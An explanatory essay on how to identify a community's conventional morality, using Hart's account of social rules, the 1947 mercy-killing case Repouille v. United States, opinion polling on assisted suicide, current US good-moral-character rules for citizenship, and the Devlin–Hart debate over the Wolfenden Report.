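# How to identify a community's conventional morality

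## What conventional morality is and why it is hard to identify

Conventional morality is the set of moral standards that people in a community widely share, whether or not those standards are correct. In most communities it includes a rule against lying, and in some it has included a rule that a widow must throw herself on her husband's funeral pyre. This definition follows the chapter "Justice and Morality" in H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some writers call conventional morality "positive morality", after the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, though Austin's phrase also covered etiquette and the rules of games and clubs.

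Judges need to know a community's moral standards when they have to justify a rule that no legislature wrote. Wellington (1973), in *Common Law Rules and Constitutional Double Standards*, discusses a man who murders someone to collect the victim's life insurance. Courts refuse to pay him. Wellington explained the refusal by the principle that a wrongdoer should not profit from his own wrong, which he said counts in court because of its connection with conventional morality. Deterrence is a poor explanation, since if the law of homicide does not deter someone, insurance law is unlikely to. A sceptic will reply that conventional morality is subjective, so a judge who appeals to it is only announcing a preference. Wellington rejected this reply, but because of it, judges need to find the community's standards by some means other than consulting their own.

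Legislators meet the same problem when they consider whether to punish conduct because the public thinks it immoral. In *Laws and Morals*, the next chapter of his book, Hart thought nobody could seriously dispute that conventional morality had influenced the law at all times and places. Psychologists and anthropologists meet the problem when they write questionnaires about moral attitudes, because they have to know which attitudes are moral ones. They have often had no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Morality* cites the philosopher Abraham Edel's 1962 complaint that anthropologists took morality for granted and risked confusing it with social control in general. It also cites a 2019 survey by Klenk, which found that anthropologists still had no ready way to separate moral considerations from prudential or aesthetic ones. More recently, developers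 of AI systems have met the problem too, because some of them train models on people's moral judgments or ask the public what rules a model should follow.

### What a community condemns and what is wrong

"This community condemns X" and "X is wrong" are different claims. Facts about the community's members settle whether it condemns X, but whether X is wrong is a matter for moral argument, and even a unanimous community could be mistaken about it. A historian can say without contradiction that the citizens of an ancient city saw nothing wrong in slavery and that slavery was wrong there, as it is everywhere.

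The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between two senses of the word "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions. Ethical relativists think that no code fits the normative sense and that the actual codes of societies and individuals are the only moralities. An inquiry into conventional morality does not need to settle that dispute, since both sides agree that the actual codes exist.

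Critical morality consists of the moral principles that people use to judge a community's standards. For example, a critic might object that a community's rules rest on superstition, or that they protect citizens but not slaves from violence. Hart thought that such criticism assumes that a society's arrangements should not rest on beliefs that people can show to be mistaken, and that protection from harm should extend at least to everyone able and willing to observe the same restraints. Some philosophers would not call a rule "moral" if it failed such a test, but Hart would. Members of a community respect their harmful or pointless prohibitions as much as their sensible ones, and they judge one another's characters by both. An inquirer who left out the indefensible rules would make the community's morality seem better than it is.

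A private ideal also differs from conventional morality in that other people may not share it. People dedicate their lives to scholarship or romantic love and feel guilty when they fall short, without expecting their neighbours to do the same. Cane (2012), in *Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action*, gives the example of a person who regards vegetarianism as an obligation for themselves and for nobody else. However seriously the person takes this obligation, it is not evidence of what the community holds. Other ideals are shared. A community may honour its heroes without blaming people who are not heroic, and Hart counted these shared ideals as part of its morality alongside its duties. The evidence for ideals differs from the evidence for duties, because people praise those who live up to an ideal and blame those who neglect a duty.

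### Rules and habits

Suppose most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and most men there take off their hats in church. An observer who recorded only movements would see two regular patterns. In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart asks what makes the second a rule when the first is merely a habit.

Hart begins with the regular conduct that rules and habits share. Most of the group do the same thing when the occasion arises, though not always. If the group has a habit of going out on Saturday, a man who stays home gives nobody grounds for complaint. But if the group has a rule that men take their hats off in church, a man who keeps his on will be criticized or pressed to remove it. The members consider the lapse a good reason for criticism, and so, generally, do the people criticized. At least some members must therefore see the conduct as a standard for the whole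 group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. Chess players, for example, have views about how anyone playing chess ought to move the queen, as well as all moving her in the same way.

Hart warned against treating this attitude as a feeling. A hardened swindler can have an obligation to pay the rent and feel no pressure as he slips away. People have to display the attitude by criticising others and themselves, demanding compliance, and admitting that such demands are fair. "Critical behaviour" is a convenient name for such conduct, which includes blame, demands, excuses, apologies, punishment and shunning.

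If Hart is right, critical behaviour is better evidence of a community's rules than conduct alone. People can behave alike without following a rule, as they do when they go to the cinema, and they can break rules that they hold. Many people lie, so an observer who only counted lies might conclude that the community has nothing against lying. The observer would conclude otherwise after seeing that people caught lying usually deny it, explain it away or apologise, which people don't do when they miss a film.

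Even a complete log of punishments would not show whether anybody thinks they are deserved. Hart illustrates this in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* with a traffic signal. An observer at a junction might learn that cars very probably stop when the light turns red, and might predict the traffic well, without grasping that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Some members of any group also see its rules only as a way to predict punishment. They may obey as well as neighbours who accept the rules, but they say "I'll suffer for it if I'm caught" where those neighbours say "I shouldn't have done that".

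This account is imprecise in two ways. Hart gave no figure for how many members must accept a rule before the group has it, and compared the question to asking how many hairs a man may have and still be bald. A group can also have a rule that a minority breaks and rejects as a standard.

Hart came to see the other weakness himself and, as Cane records, gave up the view that his account of social rules explains morality. People follow some rules partly because everyone else does, such as the rules about hats in church. But they may condemn cruelty for reasons of their own, and would keep condemning it if their neighbours stopped. A shared morality may therefore consist largely of convictions that happen to agree. Calling it "conventional" means only that the community accepts its standards. This changes the account of what a shared morality consists of, but it has less effect on the evidence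 for one, since people with independent convictions also blame, excuse and apologise.

### Which rules are moral

People criticise each other's grammar and table manners as well as their morals, and they use the same words to do it. Hart observed, for example, that one can say it is "wrong" to say "you was". Criticism alone therefore does not show that a rule is moral. A rule's subject matter does not show this either. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that many people morally condemn acts such as flag-burning that harm nobody. The encyclopedia adds that someone could grow up believing it morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts.

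Hart therefore looked for marks in the way people treat a rule, and settled on four.

- **Importance.** Members hold to a moral rule against strong desires and at real cost, teach it to everyone as a matter of course, and believe that life would change greatly for the worse without it. A custom that people keep up only for old time's sake fails this test, even if it was once a moral rule. Hart thought that sexual prohibitions pass it even where people feel repugnance and have no belief about harm, a ruling that other philosophers dispute.
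- **Immunity from deliberate change.** A legislature can announce that an act will be legal from 1 January. Nobody can announce that from tomorrow breaking promises will no longer be immoral. Laws may slowly alter what people think right, but that is an effect which may or may not follow. Traditions share this mark, which is why Hart found it comic that a headmaster should declare a new school tradition with effect from next term.
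- **The voluntary character of offences.** A man who kills someone by accident, having taken every possible care, escapes moral blame. People still regret the death and do not think the killing was a good thing to do; they excuse him because he could not help it. A legal system, by contrast, may punish some offences regardless of fault.
- **The form of moral pressure.** To hold someone to a moral rule, people typically remind them of it: "That would be a lie." They presume that the listener respects the rule and would feel guilty about breaking it. If members only ever used threats, the rule would be no part of their morality, though it could well be part of their law.

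Some rules are hard to classify as either law or morality. In a settlement without courts, neighbours might beat a thief and also tell him that he ought to be ashamed of himself. The beating suggests an early form of law, and the appeal to shame suggests morality. Hart accepted that when both kinds of pressure support a rule and neither is clearly the main one, there may be no answer to whether it is a moral rule or a rudimentary law.

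Cane makes a deeper criticism, arguing that none of the four marks clearly separates morality from law, at least on Hart's broad understanding of morality. He instead emphasizes that people treat morality as the ultimate standard for assessing conduct. This objection is serious if the aim is to tell moral rules from legal ones. It seems to matter less for telling moral rules from etiquette, where importance is the main distinguishing mark.

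### Three questions about one village

When people disagree about what the law is, they can usually turn to a text or an official with authority to settle it. Hart noted that a community's unofficial rules come with no such procedure for deciding what the rules are or how far a given rule extends. Anyone who wants to identify a conventional morality therefore has to make some decisions that the community has not made. An invented example shows how much the answer depends on these decisions.

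A village has 400 adults. Three hundred belong to an old congregation, and the other hundred moved in over the past few years. People say there is a rule against working on the holy day. When an inquirer asks, 180 members of the congregation say that working on the holy day is wrong, and none of the newcomers do.

A community's apparent morality depends on whose beliefs the inquirer counts. In the congregation, 60 per cent condemn holy-day work, so the ban looks like a rule of that community. In the whole village the figure is 45 per cent, and among the twelve elders it is 100 per cent. Hart's account does not settle which group to count, and Hart warns, in his remark about baldness, against expecting a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in large, mixed societies, which may have no single code that their members rank above all others. It adds that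 when a religious group's code conflicts with the wider society's, it is unclear whether to speak of two moralities or of one with a conflict inside it.

**At what level of abstraction do people agree?** A community may agree on a principle, meaning a general moral standard, or on a verdict, meaning a judgment about a particular act or a narrowly described kind of act. In the village, 360 people say that people should respect the holy day, including many newcomers who like the quiet, but only 180 say it is wrong to work on it. Only 40 blame the farmer who brought in his hay on the holy day last month with a storm coming, and nobody blames the midwife who delivered a baby on it. It is not obvious which answer is the village's real view. People who assent to the principle may never have thought about storms, and people who excuse the farmer may just be fond of him. The level of abstraction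 can also affect whether a rule looks moral in the first place. Cane cites C. D. Johnson's argument that both moral and legal requirements seem more important the more abstractly they are stated, and importance was the first of Hart's marks.

**Is the standard moral?** The 180 villagers who called holy-day work wrong mean different things by it. Forty mention a by-law that carries a fine, and would have no complaint if the council repealed it. Sixty find it bad manners, like mowing the lawn during a neighbour's party, and would not think much worse of anyone who did it. The remaining 80 say that it wrongs God and one's neighbours. They would feel guilty if they did it themselves, and they readily forgive a man who had lost track of the days. Only these 80, a fifth of the village, treat the rule in the way Hart described. A stricter inquirer might hesitate to count even all of them, since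 a morality can derive from a religion without being identical to it, and some of the 80 might regard the day as a religious observance that binds only believers.

So two inquirers could both count correctly and still reach different conclusions. One could poll the congregation about the general rule, take "wrong" at face value, and report that the community condemns holy-day work by three to two. The other could ask the whole village about the farmer and his hay, and report that nine people in ten do not blame him.

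## A mercy killing and the moral conventions of 1947

On 12 October 1939, a New York elevator operator named Louis Repouille killed his thirteen-year-old son Raymond with chloroform. His wife was out shopping, and he had sent his other children out of the apartment. Raymond had a brain injury from birth, was blind and mute, and had malformed limbs. He had spent his whole life in a small crib. On 22 September 1944, Repouille applied for American citizenship. The law required applicants to show "good moral character" for the five years before they applied, and the killing fell inside that period by about three weeks.

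A district judge granted Repouille citizenship, and the government appealed. In *Repouille v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled against him by two votes to one, and Learned Hand (1947) wrote the opinion. Congress had not defined good moral character, so Hand used a test his court had recently adopted. The test was whether the conduct would outrage "the moral feelings, now prevalent generally in this country" or, as he also put it, whether it conformed to "the generally accepted moral conventions current at the time". The judges therefore had to set aside their own view of mercy killing and establish what other Americans thought of it.

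### Hand's evidence

Hand admitted that he had no good way to find out what the public thought. He wrote that the test was difficult to apply without "some national inquisition, like a Gallup poll", and that courts would be unable to answer some questions. In those cases the applicant would lose, whatever the public's actual view, because the burden of proof was his.

The killing was a crime, but Hand did not think this settled whether people found it immoral. He argued that most people do not think an act is wrong just because it is illegal, and that few expect anyone to be as obedient as Socrates, who accepted a death sentence rather than escape from prison. He cited the Abolitionists, who defied laws they thought unjust. He also said that the question was not necessarily settled by the argument that mercy killing must be immoral until the law provides safeguards against abuse.

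Hand's best evidence came from Repouille's criminal trial. Prosecutors had charged Repouille with first-degree manslaughter, although Hand thought the facts plainly amounted to murder. Valdez (2025) reports in *What the "Good Moral Character" Test Reveals About Eugenics in Immigration Law* that the jury took less than an hour. It convicted Repouille of second-degree manslaughter, which presupposes that the killing was not deliberate, and recommended the "utmost clemency". Hand called the verdict "utterly absurd" on the facts and concluded that the jurors felt no moral repulsion at the crime. The trial judge imposed a sentence of five to ten years but suspended it and put Repouille on probation, so Hand supposed that the judge did not seriously disagree with the jurors.

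This reads too much into the leniency. According to Valdez, the trial judge also told Repouille that his son's condition "did not give you the right to kill him". The judge was lenient even though he condemned the killing, and the jurors may have been too. They may also have been thinking of the four surviving children, who depended on their father's wages of $25 a week. Mercy towards an offender is evidence that people pity him or find his act excusable, but only weak evidence that they think he did nothing wrong.

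Hand hesitated to treat the trial as decisive because he knew of a similar offender in Massachusetts who had gone to prison for life. He gave no name or details, so it is hard to tell whether people in Massachusetts judged mercy killing more harshly, whether the facts of that case were worse, or whether the law left the court less room for leniency.

### A tentative answer

Hand wrote that the outcome "must needs be tentative", but he was fairly confident that "only a minority of virtuous persons" would approve of the "practise" when it was left in "private hands", even under provocation as great as Repouille's. The court reversed the grant of citizenship but told Repouille that he could apply again, since the killing had happened more than five years earlier. Valdez records that he became a citizen several years later.

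Hand's answer doesn't quite match the test, which concerned generally prevalent moral feelings rather than those of virtuous persons. He also judged a "practise" instead of Repouille's conduct, and a practice is more general and easier to condemn. Conduct can also fall short of justifiable without outraging anybody. And although Hand declined to say that the lack of legal safeguards made mercy killing immoral, his conclusion relies heavily on the words "private hands".

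The conclusion also does not follow from the evidence. The decisions of the jury and the trial judge suggested tolerance, and Hand had conceded that "great numbers" of highly virtuous people approved of ending such a life. His only contrary evidence was one case from Massachusetts. Those who approved may still have been a minority, but nothing in the opinion shows that they were.

### Frank's dissent

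Jerome Frank, the third judge, thought the method mattered more than the result. Repouille could reapply, but the delay might harm a later applicant, such as a professional who could not practise in some states until he became a citizen. In his dissent Frank pointed out that the district judge had presumably applied the same test and found for Repouille, and that the majority had no better sources of information than the district judge had. He quoted Gibbon's remark that someone who talks of "the opinion of the world at large" usually means the few people he happens to have talked to.

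Courts may accept some facts without formal proof, under a doctrine called judicial notice. Frank observed that, because courts have so few staff to make inquiries, judicial notice sometimes amounts to "judicial ignorance". Hand's information about Massachusetts had reached the court informally.

Frank was inclined to think that Congress had meant the standard to be "the attitude of our ethical leaders", which a court could learn without much difficulty. Since earlier decisions tied the court to public opinion instead, he would have sent the case back to the district judge. Both sides could then have submitted reliable information about what people thought, and the judge could have added to it. All of this would have gone into the record, where it could be tested on a later appeal. Frank wanted something better than a guess, though he called certainty unattainable on a subject like public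 opinion. It's hard to see what the majority would have lost by agreeing.

### Whose beliefs count

Frank's remedy still requires somebody to decide whose opinions to collect. The majority of the public is the natural choice, but a bare majority is not general acceptance. Suppose 55 per cent of Americans condemned what Repouille did and 45 per cent did not. He should pass the first version of Hand's test, because there would be no general outrage. But on one reading of the second version he should fail, because no generally accepted convention would permit the act. Hand treated the two versions as the same, and they are in a community that mostly agrees. When people are divided, which is when a court most needs a test, the two versions give different results.

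A judge who counts only virtuous people, to exclude those whose opinions about killing nobody would want to consult, has to decide who is virtuous. Choosing them partly by their views on mercy killing fixes the result in advance. If the judge instead uses other traits, such as honesty and care for their families, the beliefs of this smaller group are as unknown as everyone else's.

Ethical leaders are easier to find, have usually thought about the matter, and publish their views. But two years later, in *Schmidt v. United States*, another Second Circuit naturalization case, Hand saw no reason to suppose that clergymen would estimate the public's morality more reliably than judges could. This is a fair reply if leaders serve as witnesses to what the public thinks, but Frank seems to have wanted their attitude to be the standard itself. A court applying that standard would identify conventional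 morality only where the public follows its leaders. Otherwise, it would be closer to applying critical morality, with the leaders supplying the principles.

The jurors had a clear advantage over all the others because they knew the facts. Their agreement is also stronger evidence of public opinion than a sample of twelve might suggest. If only half the public had favoured clemency, the chance that twelve people drawn at random would all favour it is about one in 4,000. Even if 80 per cent had favoured it, the chance would be only 7 per cent. But jurors persuade one another, and lawyers help choose them, so their votes are far from independent. They were also deciding on guilt and punishment rather than moral character. In cases about sexual morality, English judges raised the larger question of whether a jury can represent the views of a community at all.

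### What a poll would have settled

In 1947, Gallup found that 37 per cent of Americans supported letting doctors end a patient's life by painless means. That fits Hand's guess about a minority, but the question was about what the law should allow doctors to do, and Hand had expressly set aside opinion on "legally administered euthanasia". Someone could oppose any change in the law and still decline to condemn a desperate father, much as the trial judge upheld the law and let Repouille go home.

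The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. Pollsters measure this with a split sample, in which they divide respondents at random and give each half a different wording. The halves differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. Gallup has one question on this subject that describes a doctor ending a patient's life by painless means, and BioEdge (2026) reports that support for it has not fallen below 64 per cent since 1990. Another, introduced in 1996, asks whether doctors should be allowed "to assist the patient to commit suicide", and Gallup's trend shows support as low as 51 per cent. Some of the gap of 13 points or more may reflect a real moral distinction, because giving a lethal drug and helping a patient to take one are different acts. The rest presumably comes from the word "suicide".

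People also separate what is legal from what is moral, as Hand supposed. Gallup (2024) found that 66 per cent of respondents thought the law should allow doctors to assist a suicide, but only 53 per cent called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable.

By May 2026 that figure had fallen to 49 per cent, with 45 per cent calling it morally wrong, according to Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll*. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults and gives a margin of error of four points for each percentage. The margin for the difference between two answers in the same poll is nearly eight points, so a four-point lead does not show which view is more common. A judge applying Hand's test to assisted suicide today would find, from excellent data, that Americans have no generally accepted convention about it.

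People may not agree that physician-assisted death is a moral question. When Pew Research Center (2026) let respondents answer that it is "not a moral issue", 29 per cent did so, while 34 per cent called it acceptable and 35 per cent called it wrong. An inquirer who only wants to know how many people condemn the practice can combine the first two groups. Combining them would be a mistake if the inquirer wants to know what moral standard people hold, because the 29 per cent say they hold none on this question.

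Polls also miss people who never answer the phone. Gallup weights its sample to match the population by age, race, education, party and several other traits. This restores the balance between young and old, but it cannot correct for differences between the young people who answer and those who hang up. If people with firm moral views are more willing to share them with a stranger, a poll will exaggerate how common such views are.

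Those who do answer may never have considered the question before. The Miami Herald reported that five of the 20 behaviours in Gallup's 2026 survey lost between six and nine points of moral acceptability in a single year. It seems at least as likely that many respondents hold these opinions loosely as that American morality changed that fast. A poll also counts a casual opinion the same as a lifelong conviction, which is a serious defect when the legal test is whether people would be outraged. Hart's first mark of a moral rule was its importance to the people who hold it, and a choice between "acceptable" and "wrong" does not measure that.

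A better survey was possible even in 1947. If the case had gone back to the district judge as Frank wished, the parties could have described a father in Repouille's position to respondents and asked them separately whether he did wrong, whether he had an excuse, and whether they would think him a man of bad character five years later. The last was the statutory question, but Hand's opinion mostly discusses the act. The two sides would have fought over the description, though. Hand assumed that Repouille acted to help his other children. Valdez adds that Repouille told the police his son was a burden "to him and his family", and that his wife, finding the door locked, remembered his earlier threats to kill the boy and ran out screaming. Respondents might well have judged him less harshly if they had heard only Hand's version.

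### Marriage and adultery

Hand had taken his test from *United States v. Francioso*, which the court decided earlier in 1947. Francioso had married a relative. According to Knowt's *Study Notes on United States v. Francioso and Repouille v. United States*, Hand noted that a church had sanctioned the marriage and that custom had at times permitted such unions, and he let Francioso become a citizen. This is better evidence than the court had in *Repouille*, and better than a clergyman's guess about what the public thinks. A church that blesses a marriage shows by its conduct that it does not condemn it, and many people belong to churches.

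The court had little difficulty with adultery cases, two of which Valdez compares with *Repouille*. In *Estrin v. United States* (1935), a man admitted to one act of adultery, and the court, with Hand in agreement, refused him citizenship in four paragraphs. It noted that adultery was a crime in New York and said that "no argument is needed" to show that it offended the community's standards. Twelve years later, in *Repouille*, Hand explained at some length why a crime need not be a moral offence. In *Johnson v. United States* (1951), the applicant had left his wife and child for a younger woman. Hand remarked that people differ about moral conduct as much as they do about beauty, but ruled against Johnson without much trouble.

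Valdez finds it shocking that the judges were sure about adultery and torn about the killing of a disabled child. She traces the difference to eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who could have children, which encouraged people to see disabled lives as burdens. Hand did describe Raymond's existence as lower than "all but the lowest forms of sentient life".

One possible reply is that the judges' confidence matched the public's. Zeale's *Gallup fewer Americans say birth control having children outside of marriage* reports that 89 per cent of respondents in Gallup's 2026 poll called extramarital affairs morally wrong, about twice the share that condemned assisted suicide. If opinion in 1947 followed a similar pattern, Hand was right to find adultery the easier case. But the comparison is imperfect, because assisted suicide involves a patient who asks to die, and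 Raymond could not ask for anything. And if the public of 1947 did place little value on disabled lives, an accurate application of Hand's test would have carried that prejudice into the law. Better polling would not answer this objection to making citizenship depend on conventional morality.

### "Good moral character" today

Congress listed specific bars to good moral character in 1952, and since 1990 officials rather than judges have decided who becomes a citizen. The current regulation, eCFR's *Good moral character*, permanently bars anyone convicted of murder. An affair during the statutory period that tended to destroy a marriage is also a bar, unless the applicant shows extenuating circumstances. Officers may consider earlier conduct if it seems relevant to the applicant's present character, so a man in Repouille's position could no longer rely on waiting three weeks to apply.

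Where the list leaves a question open, officers apply "the standards of the average citizen in the community of residence". Hand asked about the beliefs of the whole country, while the regulation refers to the place where the applicant lives, so the same conduct could in principle pass in one town and fail in another. The phrase has a long history in immigration decisions. In *In the Matter of T*, for example, officials explained that good moral character "does not mean moral excellence" and that moral standards vary with time and place. In *In the Matter of O*, a case about adultery, they found no evidence that Americans had come to tolerate adultery as part of average behaviour, and took this as a reason to assume that the old standard still held.

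US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which now decides these cases, tightened its approach in August 2025. Its memorandum *Restoring a Rigorous, Holistic, and Comprehensive Good Moral Character Evaluation Standard* (2025) tells officers to look for positive attributes, such as caregiving, education, steady work and community involvement, as well as for misconduct. It cites *Repouille* in noting that a "moral conventions" test may be difficult to apply, but maintains that the test still has "discernible content".

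It also directs officers to weigh acts "contrary to the average behavior of citizens", including some lawful ones. This ignores Hart's distinction between a habit and a rule. If most drivers in a town speed, speeding is average behaviour there, even if they blame one another for it.

On 25 August 2026 the US immigration agency revived neighbourhood investigations of citizenship applicants. The law has permitted these since 1952, but officials abandoned them in 1991, according to Alvarez's *Applying for U.S. Citizenship?* (2026). Officers may now question an applicant's neighbours, employers and coworkers. The agency wants "unrehearsed" observations that an interview with the applicant cannot supply, according to 愛傳媒's *要當美國人更難了 美國移民局恢復「鄰里調查」* (2026), which also reports worries about biased or mistaken neighbours. The investigations could reveal something about local standards, because people's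 complaints about someone show what they condemn. But officers conduct them to learn about the applicant, and a few neighbours are a poorer sample of a community than a jury is.

Then, on 4 November, the agency issued a memorandum on family support and public benefits. Lerner (2026), in *USCIS Just Made Your Family's Benefits Record a Naturalization Question*, explains that officers may now count even the lawful receipt of benefits against an applicant if they find "intentional avoidance of self-sufficiency". The American Bazaar's *New USCIS guidance on good moral character determination for N-400 application* (2026) says that receiving benefits does not automatically disqualify anyone, and gives the example of someone who cuts their working hours solely to keep food assistance. Many Americans may well disapprove of that person. But a memorandum that changes what officers look for does not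 immediately change what the average citizen thinks.

In a footnote, Frank had urged his colleagues to consider how a competent administrative agency would handle their problem. An agency now faces that problem many times a day. Its 2025 memorandum has officers review documents and question applicants about their conduct, but gives them no procedure for finding out what the average citizen thinks of that conduct.

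## Homosexuality in 1950s Britain: whether public disgust is a moral standard

In the 1950s a man in Britain could go to prison for consensual sex with another man, even in private. The mathematician Alan Turing, who had helped break German codes during the war, took his own life in 1954 after a court convicted him under this law. Lee recounts in *Radio, The Listener and The Times* that the Home Office set up a committee on the subject later that year, because some prominent men had been prosecuted and because of the risk of blackmail. John Wolfenden chaired it, and it reported in September 1957.

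The Wolfenden Report recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adult men in private should no longer be a crime. It held that the criminal law exists to preserve public order and decency, to protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and to prevent exploitation. Outside those purposes, it argued, there must remain a realm of private morality and immorality that is "in brief and crude terms, not the law's business". The report added that this did not mean condoning private immorality.

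The report's best-known critic, the English judge Patrick Devlin, argued in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), a lecture to the British Academy, that no such realm exists. He objected to the committee's principle but did not oppose changing the law. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that he could not recall sending a man to prison in a case without any danger of corruption, and that he doubted punishment did any good. He had suggested to the committee that Parliament keep the offence of buggery and relax the law on lesser acts, which he called an illogical English compromise. Devlin wanted lawmakers to find out what the public thought because he believed that a society's survival could depend on it, whereas Learned Hand had to find out in *Repouille* because of the test his court had adopted.

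### Shared ideas

Devlin first pointed out that the committee had itself assumed a public morality. It wanted to keep the laws against corrupting youth and against living on the "immoral" earnings of a homosexual prostitute, and those laws make little sense unless society thinks homosexuality wrong. Bloom (2017), arguing from the opposite side in *Sodomy Laws and Morality*, similarly observes that supporters and opponents of reform have generally both assumed that gay and lesbian sex is immoral, and have disagreed only about whether the law may enforce morality. A premise that both sides of a public argument accept is fair evidence of conventional morality. But Bloom objects that this debate ignores lesbians and gay men, who are members of the community too.

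Devlin held that a collective moral judgment, as opposed to a large number of private opinions, requires that the conduct affect society. Nine men out of ten, he said, may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still think it none of their business. Englishmen of his day took this view of religion, whereas their ancestors had punished heresy because they thought it would destroy society. Devlin's requirement is close to Hart's point that people who have a rule, and not just a habit, see it as a standard for the whole group.

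Devlin then argued that immorality can always affect society. People form a society by sharing ideas about how to behave and how to govern themselves, and if they lose their basic agreement about good and evil, they will drift apart. His main example was monogamy, which England adopted because it was Christian but kept because it had become part of the structure of English society. A non-Christian who wants to live in that society therefore has to accept it. Devlin concluded that society may use the law to protect its morality, as it uses the law of treason to protect its government.

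Devlin found support in the law of homicide. A man who kills someone at the victim's request is no danger to anybody else, yet the victim's consent is no defence to murder. Devlin thought the only explanation was that the law protected a moral principle, the sanctity of life.

### The man in the jury box

In the lecture, Devlin asked how a lawmaker can ascertain society's moral judgments. He thought a majority was not enough and that the assent of every citizen was too much to ask. He turned to the "reasonable man" of English law, who is not expected to reason about anything and whose judgment "may be largely a matter of feeling". Devlin preferred to call him the man in the jury box. He said a moral judgment of society must be one on which "any twelve men or women drawn at random" might be expected to agree unanimously after discussion.

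Near the end, Devlin restated the test. A practice is immoral for the purposes of the law if the reasonable man believes it is immoral and also believes, honestly and dispassionately, that no right-minded member of his society could think otherwise. The reasonable man does not have to be correct. Devlin was trying to identify conventional morality, and he said that his test made immorality a question of fact.

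The jury test is much more demanding than a majority vote. Suppose only one person in twenty thinks a practice is acceptable. Nearly half of all juries drawn at random would include at least one such person, so the condemnation would pass only if discussion usually won the dissenters over. A lawmaker who applied this test would find rather few moral standards to enforce, mostly about violence and theft. In 1963 The Spectator's *The Crime-Makers* described the difficulty of saying which morality was the recognised one when Britain had dozens of different patterns, sexual and otherwise.

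Devlin did not take it that seriously, because he never proposed holding the discussion. Immorality, he said, is what every right-minded person "is presumed to consider to be immoral", and a judge or legislator does the presuming. He told his audience that there was a general abhorrence of homosexuality but offered no evidence. Jerome Frank's complaint about Hand, that a judge has no special access to public opinion, applies more strongly to Devlin, since Hand at least worried about the problem.

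The word "right-minded" causes more problems. Devlin acknowledged that some people sincerely believed homosexuality to be neither immoral nor unnatural. If these people count as right-minded and one of them sits on the jury, it may never agree. If they are excluded as not right-minded, the jury will always agree, because everyone who would have dissented has been removed.

Devlin's remarks on abortion show how easily this can happen. He believed that "a great many people nowadays do not understand that abortion is wrong". By his own test, so much dissent should have shown that abortion was not immoral for the purposes of the law. Instead, he treated the dissenters as mistaken and blamed a lack of clear moral teaching. In that passage he judges the public by Christian doctrine, which is a critical morality.

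Devlin had better evidence when he wrote about real juries. It was a crime to have sex with a girl under sixteen, but a man under twenty-four had a defence if he had reasonable cause to think she was older. The defence ought to have been hard to establish, but Devlin reported that juries hardly ever convicted a man who raised it, however often judges told them that the law was there to protect young girls from themselves. These verdicts show what people did over many cases, with the facts in front of them, and they went against the statute. Devlin concluded that laws about morality will not work for long if jurors reject them.

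English jurors had to meet a property qualification, which kept out most women and many poorer men, so they were not a random sample of the public. Jurors were also less free to discuss homosexuality, because one who cited personal experience in disagreeing with the others would have been confessing to a crime.

English courts soon gave juries something like the task Devlin had imagined. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart discusses the case of Shaw, who was convicted of conspiracy after publishing a directory of prostitutes. The House of Lords upheld the conviction, and the offence leaves jurors to decide what counts as corrupting public morals. Jurors give no reasons for their verdict, so it does not reveal which standard they applied, and another jury may apply a different one.

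### Where disgust comes in

In his lecture, Devlin uses the jury box, not public disgust, to identify the recognised morality. Many of his critics nevertheless read him as saying that whatever disgusts the public is immoral. *The Crime-Makers*, for example, treats "intolerance, indignation and disgust" as his criteria. For Devlin, disgust helps to answer a separate question, which is how much immorality a society will tolerate. Most people in 1959 thought adultery wrong, and Devlin thought it as harmful to the social fabric as homosexuality. But the public also saw adultery as a human weakness that did not call for prison, so the law did not punish it.

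Devlin said the law should punish only what lies beyond the limits of tolerance. He thought disgust was a good sign that people are reaching those limits, provided it is "deeply felt and not manufactured", but society must also judge deliberately that the practice injures it. On homosexuality, he said people should ask whether, "looking at it calmly and dispassionately", they find it so loathsome that its very existence among them offends them. In that case, he could not see how anyone could deny society the right to stamp it out. He also said lawmakers should respect privacy where they can and be slow to act, since indignation may have subsided by the next generation.

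This is more careful than his critics allowed, but the two questions are still less separate than they look. Devlin also described a moral judgment, except where people attribute it to God, as "simply a feeling" that anyone right-minded who acted differently would have to admit he was in the wrong. If a moral judgment is a feeling, an inquirer needs some way to tell it from squeamishness. Devlin suggested only that the feeling should be deep, calm and widely shared, but people can also be deeply and calmly disgusted by the thought of eating insects.

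Devlin's best example was cruelty to animals. It disgusts nearly everyone, and nobody would dismiss that disgust as prejudice, although until fairly recently people had not thought much about the subject. Devlin took this to show that argument does not settle such matters. It seems at least as plausible that people see the disgust as moral because they can say what is wrong with cruelty, namely that the animal suffers.

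There was also some reason to doubt that people felt as strongly against homosexuality as Devlin supposed. He himself believed that judges no longer imposed severe sentences where there was no danger of corruption, yet people usually punish severely what they consider an abominable vice. But as with the jury that convicted Repouille, leniency does not prove that the judges thought the conduct innocent.

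### Hart's reply

Hart answered Devlin in a BBC radio talk, "Immorality and Treason", on 14 July 1959. According to Lee, he argued that a legislator should ask whether the general morality rests on "ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding", whether people falsely believe that those who break the rule are dangerous in other ways, and whether they understand the misery and blackmail that punishment causes. His case did not depend on denying that the British public condemned homosexuality.

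These are questions for critical morality, and Hart asked them after the public's morality had been identified. He could therefore accept that a prohibition based on repugnance was a genuine part of British morality and still call it a bad ground for a criminal law.

Hart also attacked Devlin's argument from social cohesion. *Legislating Morality* (Bassham, 2012) describes the three readings that Hart gave it over the years. The first is a factual claim that societies fall apart when they lose their shared morality. Devlin gave almost no evidence for this, and Hart noted that European countries that had long ago stopped punishing homosexual acts had not fallen apart. The second is that a society is its shared morality. Any change in the morality then ends the society by definition and starts another one, but this does not show whether the change is bad. The third is that a majority is entitled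 to preserve a moral environment it values.

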